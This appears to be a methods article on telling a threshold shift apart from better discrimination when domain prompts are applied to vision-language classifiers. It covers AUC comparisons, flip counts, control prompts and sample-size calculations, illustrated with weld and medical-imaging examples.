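Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 even though it hardly responded to the policy. About half the cases are prohibited, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67. Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose policy-shift score was only 4.8, and trained it partly on pairs in which the image stayed the same but a change in policy changed the answer. Its higher policy-shift score is progress in applying a written standard, and a uniform threshold shift could not have produced it, but it is not evidence that the model perceives images better.

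### The claims a threshold shift can support

Whether a threshold shift is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many of the welds are good. On the 1,000 weld photographs from the first section, the stricter prompt accepted 120 fewer bad welds and rejected 38 more good ones. That is an improvement if accepting a bad weld does at least a third as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is certainly true for aircraft but may not be for a gate that a farmer can repair in ten minutes. If the expert had passed 800 of the welds instead of 200, the same shift would have accepted only 30 fewer bad welds and rejected 153 more good ones. It would then be an improvement only if accepting a bad weld did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

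A user with such a result can fairly claim that the prompt fits the model to this expert at this prevalence, and that it reduces total error when misses and false alarms are weighted as stated. This can be very useful, particularly when the model gives no scores and the user has no other way to set the cut-off. The user cannot claim that the model recognises bad welds better, because the ranking of the welds has not changed. The result also does not show agreement with experts in general, since a colleague with a different threshold might prefer the old prompt.

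## How to tell a threshold shift from better discrimination

A few hundred images with expert labels are often enough to show whether a domain prompt has changed the ranking, although detecting small changes takes many more. The first step is to split the images into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all images of the same weld or patient in the same set. Users should choose prompt wordings and cut-offs using only the tuning set, then run every comparison below on the test set.

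### Getting a score for every image

Yes-or-no answers give only one point on the ROC curve, so most of the tests need a graded score. There are three common ways to get such a score.

The most precise uses the probability that the model assigns to each answer word. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, tested this on six collections of medical images. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" just before the model wrote its answer and calculated

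score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

A model that always writes the more likely word has a cut-off of 0.5 on this score. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of probability the model gives to other words. For MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, the average AUC over 14 chest X-ray findings was 0.819 with this score and 0.777 with P(yes) alone. On two of the other collections, P(yes) alone did slightly better.

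Small choices in reading the probabilities also matter. *Represented but misread* adds up the different spellings of each answer and excludes cases where the two answers together have less than 30% of the probability. It also averages the log-odds over both orders of the answer options. One of its models classified 89% of short messages as AI-generated when the prompt named the options in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

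Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. Users can estimate the score by asking the same question many times and calculating the share of yes answers, but n runs give only n + 1 possible values. Sampling works worst for images far from the model's own threshold. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' tests, the best cut-off was 0.005. An image with that score would get one yes in 200 runs on average, but 37% of such batches would contain none, so 200 runs could hardly distinguish it from an image with a score of 0.001.

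Users can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but many images may get the same rating. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared stated confidence with answer-word probabilities for detecting unsafe text. For QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched off, at a cut-off that allowed 1% false alarms, average recall was 30.6% with probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. On five of the nine test sets, recall with stated confidence was zero. The two scores ranked the texts similarly overall, so stated confidence may be good enough for a rough comparison of AUCs but not for choosing a strict cut-off.

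### Models that reason before answering

If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final word depends on the reasoning it happened to write. After writing "so this weld is sound", it will almost certainly answer yes, even if it raised serious doubts earlier. Chegini and colleagues tracked how the probability changed word by word. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

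Reasoning generally raised accuracy in these tests, but it also made many wrong answers look certain. At a 1% false-alarm rate, reasoning lowered the recall of a Llama model trained to detect unsafe text from 40.0% to 13.8%. But when QwQ-32B checked answers to questions about COVID-19 for unsupported statements, reasoning raised recall at the same false-alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores from with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%.

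When a model reasons before answering, its probability of answering yes after one chain of reasoning r is P(yes | image, prompt, r). The threshold analysis should use the average of this probability over all the chains the model might have written. Averaging the final probabilities from several runs gives an estimate. Switching reasoning off takes less compute, but it tests the model in a different mode from the one most users will choose.

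The model's confidence over the whole reasoning chain is a poor substitute. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems from a small reasoning model. A popular confidence score of this kind mainly measured chain length, and after adjustment for length it carried no information about whether the answer was correct. A domain prompt with a long checklist might therefore change this score by lengthening the reasoning, without changing how the model judges the image.

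### Comparing AUCs on the same images

Compared with a generic prompt, a domain prompt should raise the model's AUC if it supplies missing criteria and leave it unchanged if it only shifts the threshold. The AUC should also barely change if the model cannot detect the relevant detail, but in that case it will be low under both prompts.

The model needs to classify the same images with both prompts. A difficult image then tends to lower both AUCs, so much of its effect cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other. Using the same images also keeps the two thresholds comparable, because a model's threshold can depend on the images. Rayeed and colleagues found that models classified pairs of photographs as "same animal" more readily as the pairs became harder, although the prompt did not change.

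The bootstrap is a common paired test. A program randomly draws as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, then computes both AUCs on this sample and records their difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences give a confidence interval. If some welds appear in several images, the program should draw welds rather than images.

Wienholt and colleagues used this test to compare scoring methods. On a test set of 3,269 chest X-ray examinations, the AUC was 0.658 with the divided score and 0.666 with P(yes) alone. The confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlapped heavily, but the paired difference of 0.008 had an interval of 0.003 to 0.013, so the small advantage of P(yes) alone was probably real. On 204 retinal photographs, the difference was −0.005, with an interval of −0.066 to 0.054.

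A comparison of two prompts that gave the retinal result would not show that the new prompt only moved the threshold, because the interval also allows a gain or loss of five points in discrimination. To support that claim, researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, for example 0.02, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

Even when a precise estimate shows no difference in AUC, the prompt may have reordered the images without ranking them any better, as seems to have happened in the diabetic eye study. And a higher AUC may come from gains at false-alarm rates that no user would accept. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, reasoning generally raised the AUC but lowered recall at the strictest cut-offs.

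### Retuning the generic prompt

A user with scores can move the cut-off without writing a domain prompt, so the domain prompt should be compared with a retuned generic one:

1. On the tuning images, measure the domain prompt's false-alarm rate.
2. On the same images, find the cut-off for the generic prompt's score that gives the same false-alarm rate.
3. Apply both prompts to the test images, without further changes, and compare recall.

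If the domain prompt only moved the threshold, the two recalls should be about equal. If it supplied useful criteria, its recall should be higher. If the model's perception limits performance, the two recalls should be similar and low.

In the example of 1,000 welds, raising the generic prompt's cut-off until the false-alarm rate falls from 0.31 to 0.16 gives a recall of 0.50. A domain prompt with a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and a recall of 0.50 is therefore no better than the generic prompt with a higher cut-off. If the domain prompt's recall were 0.62 at that false-alarm rate, it would find 24 more of the 200 good welds, which no cut-off on the generic prompt's score could achieve without raising the false-alarm rate.

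Wienholt and colleagues show how much retuning the cut-off alone can change a model's results. For each finding, they chose the cut-off with the highest sum of recall and specificity on 234 chest X-rays, then tested it on 668 others. The table shows three findings for MedGemma-27B, with the same model and prompt before and after retuning.

| | Recall / specificity at 0.5 | New cut-off | Recall / specificity at new cut-off |
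|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.945 / 0.696 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.700 / 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850 / 0.792 |
| Tubes, wires and other devices | 0.994 / 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740 / 0.819 |

At the usual cut-off, the model classified none of the normal X-rays as normal. Retuning the cut-off raised balanced accuracy for identifying normal X-rays from 0.50 to 0.82 but left the AUC at 0.921. If a new prompt had changed the answers in the same way, researchers without access to the model's scores could easily have concluded that the prompt made the model better at distinguishing normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

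The best cut-off was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings where the researchers could choose one. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to answer no whenever the evidence was unclear.

The two prompts' false-alarm rates will rarely match exactly on the test images. With 100 negative tuning images, for example, a measured rate of 16% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. A study should therefore report both false-alarm rates on the test images, along with the recalls.

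### Counting changed answers in both directions

The flip test needs only yes-or-no answers. A pure threshold shift can change answers in only one direction, so a stricter prompt should change some answers from yes to no, but none from no to yes. Better criteria should change answers in both directions, mostly towards the expert's label. If the model cannot detect the relevant detail, the changes should not favour the expert's label more than a threshold shift would.

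Some answers change even when a user repeats the same prompt, so the test needs a second run of the generic prompt to measure this variation.

Suppose an expert has passed 200 of 400 welds. With the generic prompt, a model accepts 140 of the 200 good welds and 80 of the 200 bad ones, which gives a d' of 0.78. The table shows invented results for a second run of that prompt and for three domain prompts. Its first two columns give the number of changed answers on good and bad welds.

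| | Yes to no: good / bad | No to yes: good / bad | Accepted: good / bad | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, repeated | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 140 / 80 | 0.78 |
| Prompt A | 30 / 29 | 3 / 3 | 113 / 54 | 0.78 |
| Prompt B | 12 / 47 | 24 / 7 | 152 / 40 | 1.55 |
| Prompt C | 30 / 29 | 16 / 15 | 126 / 66 | 0.77 |

Prompt A changes 59 answers from yes to no and six from no to yes. Repeating the generic prompt changes seven from no to yes, so prompt A's six are no evidence of re-ranking, and its result fits a threshold shift. Prompt B changes 31 answers from no to yes, far more than the repeat does, and it discriminates better because it accepts more good welds and fewer bad ones. Prompt C changes as many answers in each direction as prompt B, but d' hardly changes, so it has reordered the welds without separating good from bad any better.

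Repeating the generic prompt is a fair comparison because a prompt that only makes the model stricter causes, on average, no more changes from no to yes than the repeat does. Suppose the model accepts a weld with probability p under the generic prompt and with a lower probability q under a stricter one. If the runs are independent, the chance of a change from no to yes is (1 − p)·q with the stricter prompt. With the repeat, it is (1 − p)·p, which is at least as large because p is greater than q.

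Some models, such as GPT-5.5 in the portrait study, vary so much between runs that this test needs several runs per prompt. The majority answer over five or more runs is usually more stable than a single answer.

A prompt can also shift the threshold in opposite directions for different groups, such as aircraft welds and farm gates, so researchers should count the changes separately for each group.

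### Control prompts

Domain prompts differ from generic ones in more than their criteria. They are longer, often sound stricter, and may list more reasons to reject than to accept. Control prompts keep some of these features but remove or alter the criteria:

- Irrelevant text of the same length, such as a history of the factory, shows whether any added text would have had the same effect. Random words did about as well as feature descriptions in one test of CLIP.
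- Another domain's criteria, such as rules for inspecting paintwork, keep the strict tone and the list of defects. If they make the model reject as many welds as the welding rules do, the tone probably matters more than the rules.
- Reversed criteria allow open pores and reject slight unevenness. A model that applies them should have a lower AUC against the expert's original labels. If the true criteria only moved the threshold, the reversed ones should have much the same effect, because the length, tone and number of rules are the same.
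- A bare instruction such as "say yes if unsure" contains no criteria. It shows how far one sentence can change the number of yes answers.

If perception is the limit, neither the controls nor the true criteria should change the AUC much.

If reversing the criteria does not lower the AUC, the result can be hard to interpret. The model may have ignored all the criteria, or it may have kept to its usual standard because the reversed one conflicted with it. *PARC* (2025) tested many kinds of prompt variation on 22 multimodal models, and most of those that did the greatest damage changed the expected answer. Models may therefore be particularly bad at following a prompt that reverses their usual answer.

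The bare instruction also changes more than the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) told two small text models to answer conservatively. Their criterion moved by at most 0.11, but their discrimination fell by 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale similar to d', and they refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions.

Chegini and colleagues found the opposite effect when they told QwQ-32B to label a message unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning switched on, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of messages. A threshold shift cannot explain this, because the researchers set the threshold separately for each prompt. The instruction improved the ranking, at least among the highest scores, even though it had no domain content. Retuning the threshold is therefore a cleaner baseline than adding an instruction about certainty.

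In *Represented but misread*, even stating a base rate changed d' by a statistically reliable amount in 28 of the 72 comparisons. A significant gain in d' from a domain prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt's criteria helped, unless the gain is larger than those from the control prompts.

Wording alone can have a much larger effect. In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two generated pictures people would prefer. They drew prompts from a pool of 100 that all asked for the same judgement. Randomly chosen prompts had an average AUC of 0.780. When they tried ten prompts on 20 separate examples and kept the most accurate one, its AUC on the test pictures was 0.897. Averaging the answers from all ten prompts did equally well.

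Comparing one generic prompt with one domain prompt could therefore show a gain of 0.1 unrelated to domain knowledge. Averaging over several versions of each prompt makes this much less likely.

### Editing the named feature

If a prompt includes a rule to reject welds with open pores, the most direct test is to fill the pores in the photographs and change nothing else. As in the study of erased lesions, the test needs control edits to other parts of the image, and an expert should check that the pores are gone.

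The useful measure is how far the edit moves the log-odds of "acceptable". If the domain prompt q only adds a constant k to the scores from the generic prompt p, then k cancels out:

s(edited, q) − s(original, q) = s(edited, p) − s(original, p).

Filling the pore should have the same effect under both prompts if the domain prompt only moves the threshold, but a larger effect under the domain prompt if that prompt makes the model apply the rule about pores. The numbers below are invented.

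| | Pore visible | Pore filled | Effect of filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt that only makes the model stricter | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt that makes the model apply the rule | −1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

If the model cannot detect the pore, filling it should have almost no effect under any prompt, but may have an effect when the user enlarges the photograph. The control edits are needed because some prompts make all the scores more extreme. A prompt that doubled every log-odds would double the effect of filling the pore, but also the effect of every other edit.

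Some features, such as contrast, can be varied by degree. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked models whether an image contained a pattern and varied the contrast and the prompt separately. The prompts used ten nouns for the pattern, ten words about visibility and five other sentence forms.

A similar test for welds could use cracks of different widths, along with defect-free welds to measure false alarms. If the model finds narrower cracks with a domain prompt at the same false-alarm rate, the prompt has improved its use of visual evidence. If the model finds them only by raising more false alarms, a more lenient threshold is the more likely explanation.

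### Errors that look like better discrimination

To check whether the evidence for positive and negative images varies equally, as the formula for d' assumes, researchers plot z(H) against z(F) at many cut-offs. If both groups follow bell curves, the points form a straight line,

z(H) = a + b·z(F),

where b is the width of the negative curve divided by the width of the positive one. Equal widths give b = 1. In three text models answering factual questions, Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84.

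Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives d' = a − (1 − b)·z(F), so d' depends on the threshold unless b is 1. With b = 0.6, a stricter threshold that lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.31 to 0.16 raises d' by 0.2, although the ROC curve has not changed. An AUC calculated from graded scores does not need the equal-width assumption.

The usual correction for rates of exactly 0 or 1 can also mislead. Suppose a program rejects all 95 shop-floor welds in the aircraft test (12 good, 83 bad) without examining them. The corrected recall is 0.5/13 and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/84, which give a d' of 0.75. This apparent skill comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the two groups. Studies should publish the four counts so that readers can notice such cases.

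Choosing a prompt on the test images can exaggerate its advantage. Suppose twelve prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a user tries them on 100 images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of four points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twelve would appear about 6.5 points better than it really is. Errors on the same images usually overlap, so the real exaggeration is smaller.

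Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can change both discrimination and the threshold. Cacioli reported this in March 2026, after expecting temperature to move only the threshold. He scored each answer by the average log-probability of its words and used AUC to measure how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3-8B without assistant training, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUC from 0.751 to 0.857 and moved the threshold, c, from −2.51 to −1.43. The share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, even though the score became better at identifying errors.

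When the model answers with a single word, a temperature of T only divides the log-odds by T, so the ranking doesn't change. If the model writes reasoning first, the temperature can change the reasoning and therefore the ranking. Temperature also affects scores from repeated sampling, because more images get the same answer every time when it is low. Both prompts should therefore run at the same temperature.

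### How many images the comparison needs

The standard error of d' depends on the number of positive images, n₁, and negative images, n₀:

SE² = H(1 − H) / (n₁·φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀·φ(z(F))²).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. It is small when a rate is close to 0 or 1, which makes d' less certain.

Khvatskii and colleagues do not report standard errors, so the following figures are calculated from their published results. WeldPrompt raised GPT-4o's d' from 0.90 to 1.12 on shop-floor welds meant for vehicles and boats. At baseline, the two terms in the formula are 0.037 and 0.040, which gives a standard error of about 0.28. The standard error with WeldPrompt is almost the same.

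If the two results came from different sets of welds, the difference of 0.22 would have a standard error of 0.39 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.0. These data are therefore compatible with a large improvement, no change or a substantial loss. Even the fall of 1.0 for aircraft welds is about 1.5 standard errors.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs a standard error of about 0.08, a fifth of the present one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of images, so an unpaired study would need about 25 times as many images, or 2,400 welds instead of 95.

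A paired analysis needs fewer welds, because both prompts classify the same ones. If the errors in the two d' values were correlated at 0.7, about 700 welds would be enough. The published tables do not show the actual correlation.

### Reading the results together

| Results | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| The AUC stays within the margin set beforehand, the retuned generic prompt has the same recall, and answers change in one direction | The prompt moved the threshold |
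| The AUC and recall are higher than with the retuned generic prompt, and the control prompts do not reproduce the gain | The criteria improved discrimination |
| The AUC rises, but irrelevant text or another domain's criteria raise it as much | Something other than the criteria caused the gain |
| The AUC stays the same, but more answers change in both directions than when the generic prompt is repeated | The prompt reordered the images without ranking them better |
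| The AUC is low with every prompt and removing the named feature has little effect, but enlarging the image helps | The model misses visual detail |
| The AUC is low with every prompt, but a probe finds the feature in the model's internal states | The model encodes the feature but does not use it |
| The confidence interval includes both no change and a useful gain | The study needs more images |

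A study that compares prompts should report:

- The model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting, along with the full text of every prompt.
- The four counts for each prompt, with refusals listed separately.
- The method of scoring, the AUC for each prompt and a confidence interval for the paired difference.
- The recall and false-alarm rate of the retuned generic prompt on the test images.
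- The number of answers that changed in each direction, including when the same prompt was repeated.
- The number of prompts tried and the images used to choose among them.
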